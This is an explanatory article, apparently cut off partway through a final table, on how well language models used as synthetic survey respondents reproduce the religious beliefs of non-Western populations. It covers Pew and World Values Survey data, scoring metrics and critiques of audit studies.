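# How Faithfully Language Models Simulate the Beliefs of Religious and Non-Western Populations

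## Synthetic survey respondents and why religion tests them

A synthetic respondent is a language model that answers a survey question in place of a person. A researcher might tell a model that it is a 45-year-old Buddhist woman in Thailand, ask it whether there is life after death, and record the reply as hers. The instruction that gives her country, age and religion is called a persona prompt. A few thousand such prompts, with traits in the same proportions as among Thai adults, make a synthetic sample, which many papers call a silicon sample. Researchers are drawn to synthetic samples because ordinary surveys are expensive and slow, and fewer people agree to answer them, as Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents*.

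We can check the reply against survey data on what Thai Buddhists say. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World*, a 2025 report by Evans, Lesage and colleagues, covers more than 50,000 adults in 36 countries. About half of Buddhists in Thailand said there definitely or probably is life after death, compared with two-thirds or more of Buddhists in Singapore and Sri Lanka. Rebirth is a mainstream Buddhist teaching, so a model that relied on this teaching would probably answer yes for nearly every Thai Buddhist and be wrong for about half of them. Asking about reincarnation by name would not help much, since 48% of all Thai adults said they believe in it. The survey did not define "life after death", so we don't know how many respondents had rebirth in mind and how many meant something more like heaven.

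Therefore, only the spread of replies across many imaginary women of 45 can be right or wrong, not any single reply. Most of the procedure exists to produce that spread.

### From a survey record to a simulated answer

The first step is to choose a survey that real people have already answered and that records each person's answers separately. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values and beliefs in nearly 100 countries. They used the US respondents' answers to 31 questions, including how often they attend religious services and what they think religion is for.

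The researchers then built a persona by copying up to eight traits from each respondent's record into a template: sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The line for religion begins "When asked about religion, you said:" and ends with the respondent's own answer. They left out the line for any missing trait. The prompt then told the model to answer strictly from this persona's point of view, pick one option, and return only its number. Other research groups add more information. The template of Zhao and colleagues also describes the survey, including its year and region, and sometimes gives further facts about the respondent, such as health or electricity use.

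The method used to collect a model's answers can change the result. Suppose that for every 45-year-old Thai Buddhist persona a model puts 55% of its probability on "yes" and 45% on "no". Reading off the probabilities gives an answer distribution (the share on each option) of 55 to 45, close to the human one. Taking the most likely answer each time gives 100% yes. Sampling gives a result in between that depends on the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At the temperature of 0.3 that Taday Morocho and colleagues chose, about 66% of the same model's answers would be yes. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports a similar problem in Pew's own trial of synthetic respondents, which made some answers nearly universal.

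The researcher then weights the answers, because every survey reaches some groups more easily than others. If women are 60% of the sample but 50% of the population, each woman's answer should count as 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, and each man's as 0.50/0.40, or 1.25. Each respondent's synthetic twin gets the same weight as the respondent. Some studies skip this step. Taday Morocho and colleagues did not model the survey's weights, so their figures describe agreement with the people interviewed, not with American adults in general.

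The last step is to compare the simulated answers with the human data. Success is generally called fidelity, which can mean a match in averages, in spread, in the differences between groups or in how people respond to new information. The choice of measure matters a good deal, as does the choice of baseline. Taday Morocho and colleagues also put the same questions to the same models with no persona, and calculated that random guessing would match the respondent's exact answer 27.3% of the time. Llama-2-13B matched it 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3-4B managed 39.1% and 39.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Without the no-persona run, a reader would have credited the persona with agreement that the models showed anyway. Both models are small and far behind the strongest of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about what a better model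 could do with a persona. It is also weak evidence about religious minorities, since the sample of over 2,300 people included 27 Buddhists, 16 Muslims and 14 Hindus.

All of this assumes that each synthetic respondent has a human counterpart. Zhao and colleagues distinguish using a model to fill in a real person's missing answers from the harder task of generating a whole population when the only data available are totals for traits such as age and sex. In the second task, there are no real individuals to check the synthetic respondents against.

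### From American elections to commercial panels

Most papers trace the method to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023). Argyle and colleagues argued that the bias in GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, was fine-grained and varied with demographic group, whereas critics had tended to treat a model's bias as uniform. They argued that the right prompt could therefore draw out answers resembling those of a particular group. They called this property algorithmic fidelity and set four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from text written by people. They should be able to infer the persona in the prompt from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from that persona in content and tone. Finally, the relationships among ideas, demographics and behavior should match those in human data.

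To test GPT-3, Argyle and colleagues wrote short first-person backstories from the records of thousands of real participants in American surveys, had the model continue them, and compared the results with the participants' actual answers or votes. The match was close enough to start a field of research. But the evidence came from US politics, where party loyalty predicts a great deal and there is an enormous amount of English text. Argyle and colleagues also limited their claim to groups, not individuals. In the study of votes, the only information about religion was church attendance, which indicates how observant voters are but reveals almost nothing about their beliefs.

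A model can also meet a version of the fourth criterion just by answering from the demographic label in the prompt. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models each respondent's earlier answers together with somebody else's demographic profile. They mainly tested eleven open-weight models (models anyone can download) of 7 to 72 billion parameters, on two American surveys. The differences between groups in the models' answers depended more on the profile in the prompt than on the person who had given the earlier answers. A synthetic panel can therefore reproduce well-known group differences, a common validation test, and still give a client little information about the people in those groups.

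GPT-3 also differed from current models in that it was trained to continue text and little else. Developers now fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, and add safety training, which trains it to refuse harmful requests and avoid certain claims. Either step can change how a model answers as a religious believer, so GPT-3's results, good or bad, may not hold for current models.

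Despite this, the business of selling synthetic respondents has not slowed. Wang and colleagues list market-research firms such as Toluna and Qualtrics that sell synthetic panels, and a startup, Simile, that builds agents modeled on real people for companies to survey. Pew built "digital twins" of its own panelists from their demographic profiles and earlier answers. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion in its published surveys.

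In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) counts hundreds of research papers on silicon samples and is "still confused why anyone thinks this is a good idea". His reason applies especially to religion. He points out that an election forecast predicts a number that will one day exist, and the forecaster may use any model that works, whereas an opinion poll tries to measure something much fuzzier. Belief in an afterlife is an especially fuzzy target. No later count will settle how many people hold it, so a synthetic sample can only be checked against another survey of people.

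### What a model answers, what it predicts and what it should endorse

Arguments about religion and language models often run together three questions that need different evidence.

A model's default answer is what it says when it has no persona. To collect such answers, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) used the question about God from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of adults in the United States. The researchers asked a model the question 100 times, each time telling it to think step by step and then choose one of four options. One option, "I don't believe in God now, but I used to", assumes a life story that a model does not have, but the answers still reveal something about the model's leanings. In *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests*, The Economist reported that its analysis found OpenAI's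 models more secular than survey respondents in any country.

That finding does not show that the same models would misjudge the Thai woman, because predicting what other people believe is a separate ability. An atheist who has spent thirty years studying Thai villages may predict her neighbors' answers much better than a devout Baptist who has never left Texas. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), whose questionnaire included the same item about God, suggests that what models attribute to themselves can likewise vary separately from how well they reason about other minds. In practice, though, the two are not wholly independent. When a persona prompt has little effect, as with most of the questions that Taday Morocho and colleagues asked, the simulated answer stays close to the default one, and a secular default then leads to a prediction error.

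Surveys cannot settle whether a model should endorse a belief or encourage a user to act on it. If half of Thai Buddhists expect a life after death, half of a synthetic sample of them should too, but that gives a chatbot no reason to tell a grieving user that the belief is true. Researchers can measure the endorsement that models already give. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared 20 models on whether they encourage people to join or leave particular religions. The odds of encouragement to leave were 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for the Catholic faith, and the odds of encouragement to join were 67% lower. A model with that lean could still predict accurately what Jehovah's Witnesses believe.

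*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) separates measuring how models treat religion from judging how they should treat it. It found that models mostly leave religion out when they answer everyday moral questions. The researchers asked 1,125 people how relevant religion was to each question and compared the models' answers with those expectations. Whether models should meet them remains open, as does whose judgments should count when people rate answers for training.

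### Why believers and non-Western populations are a hard case

There are three reasons to expect worse predictions for these populations than for American voters. The most obvious is that a model learns what people believe from what they write, and far more of its training text is in English than in Thai or Bengali. Within any country, people who write a lot online are also unlikely to be typical believers.

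Outsiders probably wrote much of the English text about Thai Buddhism, in textbooks, travel writing and journalism. These sources describe doctrine and striking customs better than they describe the half of Thai Buddhists who do not report a belief in an afterlife. A model may therefore learn only an association between labels, such as "Asian" and "Buddhist". *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o-mini, by having them write about invented people. The models tended to make these people Christian or unaffiliated, but the share of Muslims was highest for Black names, and the share of Buddhists was higher in texts about Asian people.

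Synthetic respondents must also reproduce beliefs that many outsiders regard as mistaken. In a survey of six countries in South and Southeast Asia, Pew Research Center found that at least half of adults in each think spells, curses or other magic influence people's lives. A developer who trains a model not to assert falsehoods has good reason to discourage the claim that curses work, but a faithful synthetic respondent has to produce that answer as often as people in those countries give it.

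The accuracy figures fit these expectations but don't show which cause matters most. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), average accuracy was 66.0% for Roman Catholics and 55.1% for Muslims. A shortage of foreign-language text cannot be the only cause, however. Wang and colleagues studied attitudes toward economic inequality and national identity in the United States, and religious affiliation and ethnic origin were still the two traits on which the models most flattened or reversed real differences.

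Much of this literature frames the problem with the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the populations that psychologists have studied most. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), for instance, compared GPT-4 with people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the correlation between human and synthetic answers tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. The acronym is a useful warning about whose answers fill the databases, but it is a poor guide to who believes what. "Non-Western" and "religious" overlap only in part, as three countries from the survey by Evans and colleagues make clear:

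| Share of adults who … | United States | India | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| say religion is very important in their lives | 38% | 82% | 7% |
| say there is definitely or probably life after death | 70% | 43% | 38% |
| believe in reincarnation | 31% | 48% | 12% |
| say ancestors' spirits can help or harm them | 36% | 55% | 20% |

On the afterlife question in the Thai example, Americans are more likely to believe than Indians, whose answers are not far from those of Swedes. A model that had learned to assume that non-Western people are more religious, and therefore expect an afterlife, would badly overestimate belief in India.

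Beliefs also vary by country among people who share a religion or have none. Large shares of Muslims nearly everywhere say there is life after death, but only 42% do in India. More than half of Christians in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana believe in reincarnation, compared with 10% in Sweden. Belief in karma is common among Muslims and Christians in South and Southeast Asia, although neither religion traditionally teaches it. Nearly two-thirds of religiously unaffiliated Peruvians expect a life after death, compared with about a third or fewer of unaffiliated Europeans. A model therefore has to know what the one-word religious label in a persona prompt implies about belief in a particular country.

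## What human surveys of belief record, and how a match is scored

The human answers in these comparisons usually come from a few large surveys, which ask different questions about similar topics. The World Values Survey began in 1981 and gives the same questionnaire to national samples, typically of a thousand people or more. Respondents answer yes or no when asked whether they believe in God, life after death, heaven and hell, and they rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. The General Social Survey (GSS) began in 1972, and its main question about God has six possible answers, including belief in a higher power that is not a personal God. An American who believes in God but has doubts counts as a yes in the World Values Survey, as does one without doubts, while the GSS records them as different answers.

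Pew's questionnaires cover a wider range of beliefs. Pew Research Center's *Buddhism, Islam and Religious Pluralism in South and Southeast Asia* draws on interviews with 13,122 adults in six countries in 2022. Its *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* draws on interviews with 10,390 adults in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam in 2023. Evans and colleagues then asked people on six continents questions that came out of these surveys and earlier Pew work on India, China and the United States.

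### How much countries differ

Evans and colleagues published these figures for five of their countries:

| Share of adults who … | Kenya | Indonesia | Turkey | Sri Lanka | Thailand | Median of 35 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe in God | 100% | 100% | 96% | 83% | 60% | 83% |
| say there is definitely or probably life after death | 80% | 85% | 84% | 67% | about 50% | 64% |
| believe in reincarnation | 66% | 17% | 9% | 62% | 48% | 33% |
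| say ancestors' spirits can help or harm them | 63% | 31% | 21% | 48% | 48% | 38% |

Kenyans and Indonesians believe in God and the afterlife at almost the same rates, but their rates of belief in reincarnation differ by 49 points. Belief in reincarnation is more common in mostly Christian Kenya than in mostly Buddhist Sri Lanka. Within Sri Lanka, 70% of Buddhists, 63% of Hindus, 47% of Christians and 17% of Muslims believe in it, so the religion stated in a persona prompt matters a great deal there.

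Belief also varies with age, but not always in the same direction. Older people are generally more likely to believe in God. In Hungary, 72% of those aged 50 and over do, compared with 44% of those under 35. But in Britain, younger adults are more likely than older adults to say there is life after death, 64% to 43%. Older Americans are slightly more likely than younger ones to say so, 73% to 65%. A model that had learned only that older people are more religious would predict the direction of the age gap correctly for belief in God in Hungary, but not for belief in an afterlife in Britain.

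National wealth is also an unreliable predictor of belief. Evans and colleagues found that people in richer countries were generally less likely to believe in God or in spells and curses. The link was much weaker for belief in ancestral spirits, and there was no link for the belief that something spiritual exists beyond the natural world.

Beliefs that sound alike can also differ in how common they are within a country. At least half of Thais believe in spells and curses, as do nearly eight in ten Cambodians. But only 16% of Thais believe in the evil eye, usually understood as a power some people have to bring misfortune on others, compared with 85% of Malaysians, according to Pew Research Center's 2022 survey.

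Combining survey answers can hide differences between countries. Similar shares of people in Nigeria (71%), the United States (70%) and Mexico (69%) said there is life after death. But the question had four possible answers, and 58% of Nigerians said there *definitely* is life after death, compared with 43% of Americans and 30% of Mexicans. A synthetic sample of Mexicans that answered like Americans would therefore count as accurate if the researcher merged the four answers into two, but not if the researcher kept all four.

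### When the question does not fit the belief

Belief in God is the most common survey question on religion, but it is one of the least informative for much of Asia. In Pew's 2022 survey of six countries, 48% of Thais and 44% of Cambodians said they believe in God, the lowest shares of any country. When interviewers asked instead about "unseen beings, like deities or spirits", 71% of Thais and 72% of Cambodians said yes, which put both countries near the top. The answers differ because Buddhism does not require belief in God. A benchmark that included only the God question would therefore classify about half of Thais as secular, and a model that made the same mistake would score well.

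Pew has tried to fix this through wording. In countries with many Christians, Muslims or Jews, it used the customary name, such as *Dios* or *Allah*. In East Asia, it told translators to use the most generic word for "god" and avoid any that belonged to one religion. The Japanese question uses *kami*, which is also the word for the spirits and deities of Shinto, and still only 42% of Japanese adults said yes. In Taiwan, 87% of Buddhists said they believe in god, the same share as among Christians. In South Korea, Evans and colleagues put the figure for Buddhists at 45%. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether Taiwanese and Korean Buddhists believe such different things or whether the generic word calls up different ideas in Mandarin and Korean.

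The afterlife question went through a similar change. Pew used to ask separately about heaven and hell in many countries, but switched to "life after death" so that it could compare answers across traditions. The wording makes a modest difference in the United States, where 67% believe in heaven, 55% in hell and 70% in life after death. In India, the broader phrase seems to miss some people who believe in reincarnation, since slightly more adults said they believe in reincarnation than in life after death.

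People's answers to one survey question can seem to contradict their answers to another. Evans and colleagues asked people to choose between "there is something spiritual beyond the natural world, even if we cannot see it" and "the natural world is all there is". Pew dropped the Bangladeshi results for this question because of a translation error. In the Philippines, where 99% believe in God, 59% chose the second statement. Filipinos with more education were 17 points more likely than others to choose the first, so the abstract wording may have confused people. Or they may think of God and spirits as part of nature. It would be reasonable to predict from belief in God that a synthetic respondent should choose the first statement, but that prediction would be wrong for most Filipinos.

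Some people also decline to answer. Only 16% of Japanese adults told Pew that they believe in karma, but nearly three in ten gave no answer, perhaps because the term was unfamiliar. Researchers commonly drop missing answers, which in this case raises the measured share of believers to about 23%. A model whose instructions require it to pick an option cannot reproduce these missing answers.

Even the same question from the same organization can produce quite different results. In Thailand, belief in God was 48% in the 2022 survey and 60% in the 2024 survey, though both used face-to-face interviews there. Over the same two years, the figure moved by no more than four points in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Sri Lanka. Sampling or translation seems a likelier cause of the Thai change than a real 12-point rise in belief. Either way, a ten-point miss on one of the Thai figures is weak evidence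 against a model.

### Who is missing, and who is asking

A benchmark covers only the people interviewers could reach and the questions they could ask. Evans and colleagues surveyed Tunisia, where 94% said religion is very important in their lives. But they did not ask Tunisians about God, the afterlife, reincarnation or ancestral spirits, so most of their comparisons cover 35 countries instead of 36. China does not allow foreign organizations to run surveys on the mainland. In Vietnam, Pew estimated that interviewers could not reach 11% of the population because of insecurity, language barriers, remoteness or official restrictions. Where it is dangerous to admit unbelief, researchers may leave out a question about God, or ask it and get answers that are hard to take at face value. The benchmarks are therefore probably weakest for some of the populations that models have the least text about.

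Survey methods also vary by country. In the 2024 survey, respondents in India, Kenya and Thailand answered in person, those in Japan and Sweden by telephone, and most of those in the United States online. According to the notes to Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), a change of method has a negligible effect on answers to some questions and a more pronounced effect on others. If people describe themselves as more devout to an interviewer in person than on an online form, some of the gap between Kenya and the United States comes from the method. A model that predicted Kenyans' beliefs perfectly would then seem to underestimate how devout they are.

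### What people say when asked about a dead grandmother

These items all ask people to state a belief, but psychologists have also studied afterlife beliefs indirectly, by describing someone who has died and asking what that person can still do. In *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues gave 10,195 people in 24 countries a story about a man named Bill, who was close to his grandmother before she fell ill and died. In one version, a doctor tells Bill that she is dead. In the other, a priest or another religious figure suited to the country tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered six yes-or-no questions. Three were about her body (whether she can still be hungry, hear Bill's voice or have a working brain), and three were about her mind (whether she still wants to talk to Bill, knows his favorite food and loves him).

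About 59% said that she still loves him and 5% that she can be hungry. Participants said yes to 47% of the questions about mental states and 16% of those about bodily ones. The share was higher for mental states in every country, which fits the theory that people naturally think of the mind as separable from the body. However, the most common set of answers in 19 of the 24 countries was no to all six questions. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

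Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* (2021), had found much the same in six populations, some of them non-Western. Participants were more likely to say that mental states survive death than that bodily ones do, but most participants said in most of their answers that mental states end too. Barrett and colleagues proposed that people's default intuition is that the mind stops with the body, which they called intuitive materialism.

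Hoogeveen and colleagues also asked participants directly how far they believed in a life after death. About 55% professed at least some belief and said that some state continues, and 20% rejected both. Another 19% professed some belief but said that nothing about the grandmother continues, and 6% did the reverse. The 19% probably overstates the number of contradictions, because anyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a seven-point scale counted as a believer. Some of that group may also think that only certain people reach an afterlife or that memories don't survive death, and some may not have been paying attention. Some of the 6% may believe that death is the end but find it cold to say that a grandmother no longer loves her grandson.

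People were also about ten percentage points more likely to say that a state continues when they read the religious version of the story. If a researcher gave a model the priest's version and compared its answers with human answers to the doctor's version, the difference in wording would therefore show up as an error by the model.

The samples differ too much for these results to be compared with Pew's. In Turkey, 28% of participants said the grandmother still loves Bill, whereas 84% of Turks told Pew's interviewers that there is life after death. But Hoogeveen and colleagues recruited their Turkish participants from an online panel, and three-quarters were men. The researchers also warn that their religiosity scale may not measure the same thing in China as in Italy. It is safer to compare answers within their own data, where the same people answered both kinds of question. Professed belief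 was still more common there than the belief that the grandmother still loves Bill.

Indirect measures can also lean toward religion. Gervais, McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Belief in belief*, found that even atheists in eight fairly secular countries intuitively preferred religious belief to atheism. People can prefer religious belief without believing themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the grandmother studies, but this preference is another thing a survey could record as religion. A synthetic respondent therefore has to answer the specific question people were asked. Being consistent across questions won't help it much, because people's own answers aren't consistent.

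### Five ways to score the same answers

Once the human answers are fixed, the researcher still has to choose how to score the model's match to them, and a lot depends on that choice. In an invented example, a survey asks how often the dead influence the living, with four ordered options: never, rarely, sometimes and often. Among the people surveyed, 50% say never, 25% rarely, 15% sometimes and 10% often. A model answers "rarely" for every synthetic respondent.

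If we number the options from 1 to 4, the human mean is 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.85. The model's mean is 2.00. A paper that compared only means would report an excellent match.

Individual accuracy is the share of people whose answer matches the one the model gives for their synthetic twin. Here it is 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Modal-answer accuracy is the share of groups or questions for which the model's most common answer is the same as the people's. On this question the model's most common answer is "rarely" and the people's is "never", so it scores zero.

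The remaining measures compare whole answer distributions. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. To turn the human answers into the model's, we move 50% up one step from "never", 15% down one step from "sometimes" and 10% down two steps from "often", for a total of 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.85. When the options are in order, we can get the same number more quickly by calculating the share of answers at or below each option in both distributions, then summing the absolute differences between these running totals.

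The representativeness score turns this distance into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

R = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

WD is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options. Dividing by N − 1 keeps R between 0 and 1, because no two answers are more than N − 1 steps apart. In the example, R = 1 − 0.85/3, or about 0.72.

Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory and ignores the order of the options. If people choose option i with share pᵢ and the model with share qᵢ, then

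D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures, in bits, how badly the model's distribution describes the human one. Its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. If the model never answers "never" but half of the people do, the divergence is infinite. The result also depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in this example gives 2 bits.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

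JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. In the example, M is 25%, 62.5%, 7.5% and 5%. The human answers diverge from M by about 0.42 bits and the model's by about 0.68, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two, is about 0.55 bits. For the same mismatch, some papers would report the square root, 0.74, and others would use natural logarithms and report 0.38, so readers have to check which version a paper uses.

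### Why one result can look good or bad

So the model that always says "rarely" is nearly perfect by its mean, fairly good by its representativeness score, poor by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and hopeless by the modal answer. It helps to put it beside some other invented models that are just as ignorant of the individuals they stand for:

| Model's answers | Mean (people: 1.85) | Individual accuracy | Modal answer | Representativeness score | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) |
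|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always "rarely" | 2.00 | 25% | wrong | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| always "never" | 1.00 | 50% | right | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| each option equally often | 2.50 | 25% | tied | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| drawn at random in the human shares | 1.85 | 34.5% | right | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Random guessing gets a representativeness score of 0.78, which is better than either model that always gives the same answer. A score in the 0.70s may therefore mean nothing, even though it sounds respectable. With these human answers, the lowest possible score is 0.28, from a model that always says "often", so 0.72 is not 72% of the way from the worst possible score to a perfect one.

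Individual accuracy and distributional match can conflict. The model that draws its answers in exactly the human shares has a perfect distribution but matches only 34.5% of individuals. A model that always answers "never" matches 50%, but it leaves out everyone who thinks the dead do anything at all. Tuning a model for individual accuracy could therefore make it give the majority answer every time, unless the persona contained enough information to distinguish believers from the rest.

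Modal-answer accuracy has the same weakness to a greater degree. In the grandmother study, the most common response was that nothing continues after death, but only 39% of participants gave it. A model that always gave that response would match the modal answer in 19 of 24 countries but disagree with 61% of participants.

The choice of questions can inflate a model's apparent accuracy as much as the choice of score. On a yes-or-no question, the representativeness score is 1 minus the gap between the human and simulated shares of yes. A program that always answered "yes" to questions about God would average about 0.78 across the 35 countries in the survey by Evans and colleagues, and would match the majority in at least 30 of them, without using any information about the country. It would score 1.00 for Indonesia and 0.33 for Sweden. If it also answered "yes" on reincarnation, it would score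 0.09 for Turkey. An average over many questions mostly reflects how many of them have a lopsided answer, and readers can't account for this unless the researcher also reports what a fixed answer would have scored.

A high score in each country doesn't show that a model distinguishes between the countries. If it predicted the American answers on life after death for Mexicans, it would score 0.99 with the four options merged into two. With all four, it could score as high as about 0.95, despite being 13 percentage points off on the share who are certain. To find out whether a model exaggerates or shrinks the differences between groups, researchers need to measure those differences directly.

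Finally, a score of 1.00 is not always a reasonable target. Pew's two surveys of Thailand, with 48% and 60% believing in God, would score 0.88 against each other. A model that scored 0.90 against one of them would match it more closely than the other survey does.

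## What models answer when given no persona

Researchers first audited models' default answers on American opinion, then compared countries, and only recently tested religion in Asia separately. They have mostly found that models answer more like Westerners than like other people. It is much less clear whether models do worse on religion than on other subjects.

### The first audits

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced the representativeness score and much of the method that later audits use. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model gave to every option with the answers of the American public as a whole and of 60 groups, including 12 religious categories. Each group's answers were closer to those of the whole public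 than any model's were.

Two of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 family. OpenAI trained davinci only to continue text, whereas text-davinci-003 also had training on human feedback. Their scores against six of the religious categories were:

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | −0.093 |
| Roman Catholic | 0.792 | 0.701 | −0.091 |
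| Muslim | 0.774 | 0.696 | −0.078 |
| Hindu | 0.775 | 0.706 | −0.069 |
| Buddhist | 0.764 | 0.709 | −0.055 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | −0.046 |

Atheists were the second-worst match of the 12 categories for the earlier model and the second-best, behind agnostics, for the later one. But the later model matched every category less well, probably because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its scores for the 12 categories differ little, all falling between 0.692 and 0.716.

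The table is also weak evidence about religious belief. The questions cover guns, privacy, food and many other topics, and only 12 of the 1,498 fall under religion. On those 12, text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of conservatives, although its answers overall were closest to those of liberals. So a model can share atheists' views on most public issues without sharing their views on religion.

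*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2023) and *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) both extended the comparison beyond the United States. *Which Humans?* sampled 1,000 answers to each World Values Survey question from one of OpenAI's GPT models and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The correlation between the model's answers and a nation's average answers fell steeply with that nation's cultural distance from the United States (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). However, the model was an outlier among all the human populations on two of the main statistical dimensions in the data, so it didn't simply answer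 like an American.

The Western lean appears even when the prompt mentions humanity in general. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer ten questions about values as "an average human being" or something similar. They placed the answers on a map of national values, where GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. These are not strictly default answers, because "average human being" is a minimal persona. But that persona makes the result worse for GPT-4o, because most people don't share the values typical of Finland.

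All five models leaned toward tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. They did not lean the same way on the dimension from traditional to secular values, which reflects the importance of religion. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were on the secular side, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average. The evidence was therefore stronger for a Western default than for a secular one.

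### Twelve countries and territories in Asia

None of these audits separated religion from other subjects in the places where it matters most to people. Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Mind the Gap*, using Pew's surveys of India, East Asia, and South and Southeast Asia, which together cover more than 50,000 people in 12 countries and territories. They tested GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and three open-weight models: Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). All five are well behind the best models of late 2026.

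The researchers gave each model a survey question with its options and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They built the human distribution from Pew's weighted responses. They also recruited translators to put the questions into local languages, including Hindi, Thai, Khmer, Sinhala and Tamil, because Pew publishes its data files in English. About 70% of the translators were native speakers.

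For scoring, they used the representativeness score, Jensen-Shannon divergence and a third measure called Hellinger distance:

H = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ))

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the human and model shares for option i. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the order of the options.

GPT-4o-Mini's representativeness was 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 94.6% and 89.9%. Shankar and colleagues concluded that models "consistently fail to accurately represent religious viewpoints", especially those of minorities.

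### Whether the gap on religion is real

The five-point drop supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to, partly because the researchers sorted questions by keyword, counting a question as religious only if its text contained "religion" or "religious". Under that rule, "Do you believe in God?" and questions about karma or reincarnation are non-religious, while a question about having neighbors of another religion is religious. The comparison therefore doesn't separate questions about belief from questions about other subjects.

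The drop also nearly disappears on the other two measures, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, where lower values mean a closer match. GPT-4o-Mini's Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.004 lower on religious questions than on all others, and its Hellinger distance was 0.008 higher. Gemini-2.5-Flash's values were lower by 0.018 and 0.019, so it did slightly better on religion by these measures.

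One possible explanation is the number of answer options. Suppose a model puts 15% of its answers one step away from where they should be. This lowers the representativeness score by 0.15 on a yes-or-no question, but by only 0.05 on a question with four ordered options. If more of the religious questions were yes-or-no, their score would be lower even if the model misplaced the same share of answers on every topic. Comparing questions with the same number of options would test this.

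Their own breakdown by subject raises another problem:

| Subject of question | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Other non-religious | 92.8% | 89.5% |
| Demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |

Religion isn't the lowest-scoring category for either model, although the text of the paper says it is. GPT-4o-Mini did worse on demographic questions, such as those about age, education and income, and Gemini did worse on the "other" group. Both models did best on government and politics, so their average over all non-religious questions should be lower than their score on that category. But the paper's headline figures for all non-religious questions are identical to its figures for government and politics. The headline gap thus seems to be between religion and politics.

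The results for the smaller models are stranger. Shankar and colleagues reported one country for each of them, with the divergences for English prompts followed by those for prompts in a local language:

| Model and country | Representativeness | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.96 | 0.47 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.95 | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
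| Mistral, South Korea (Korean) | 0.91 | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 |

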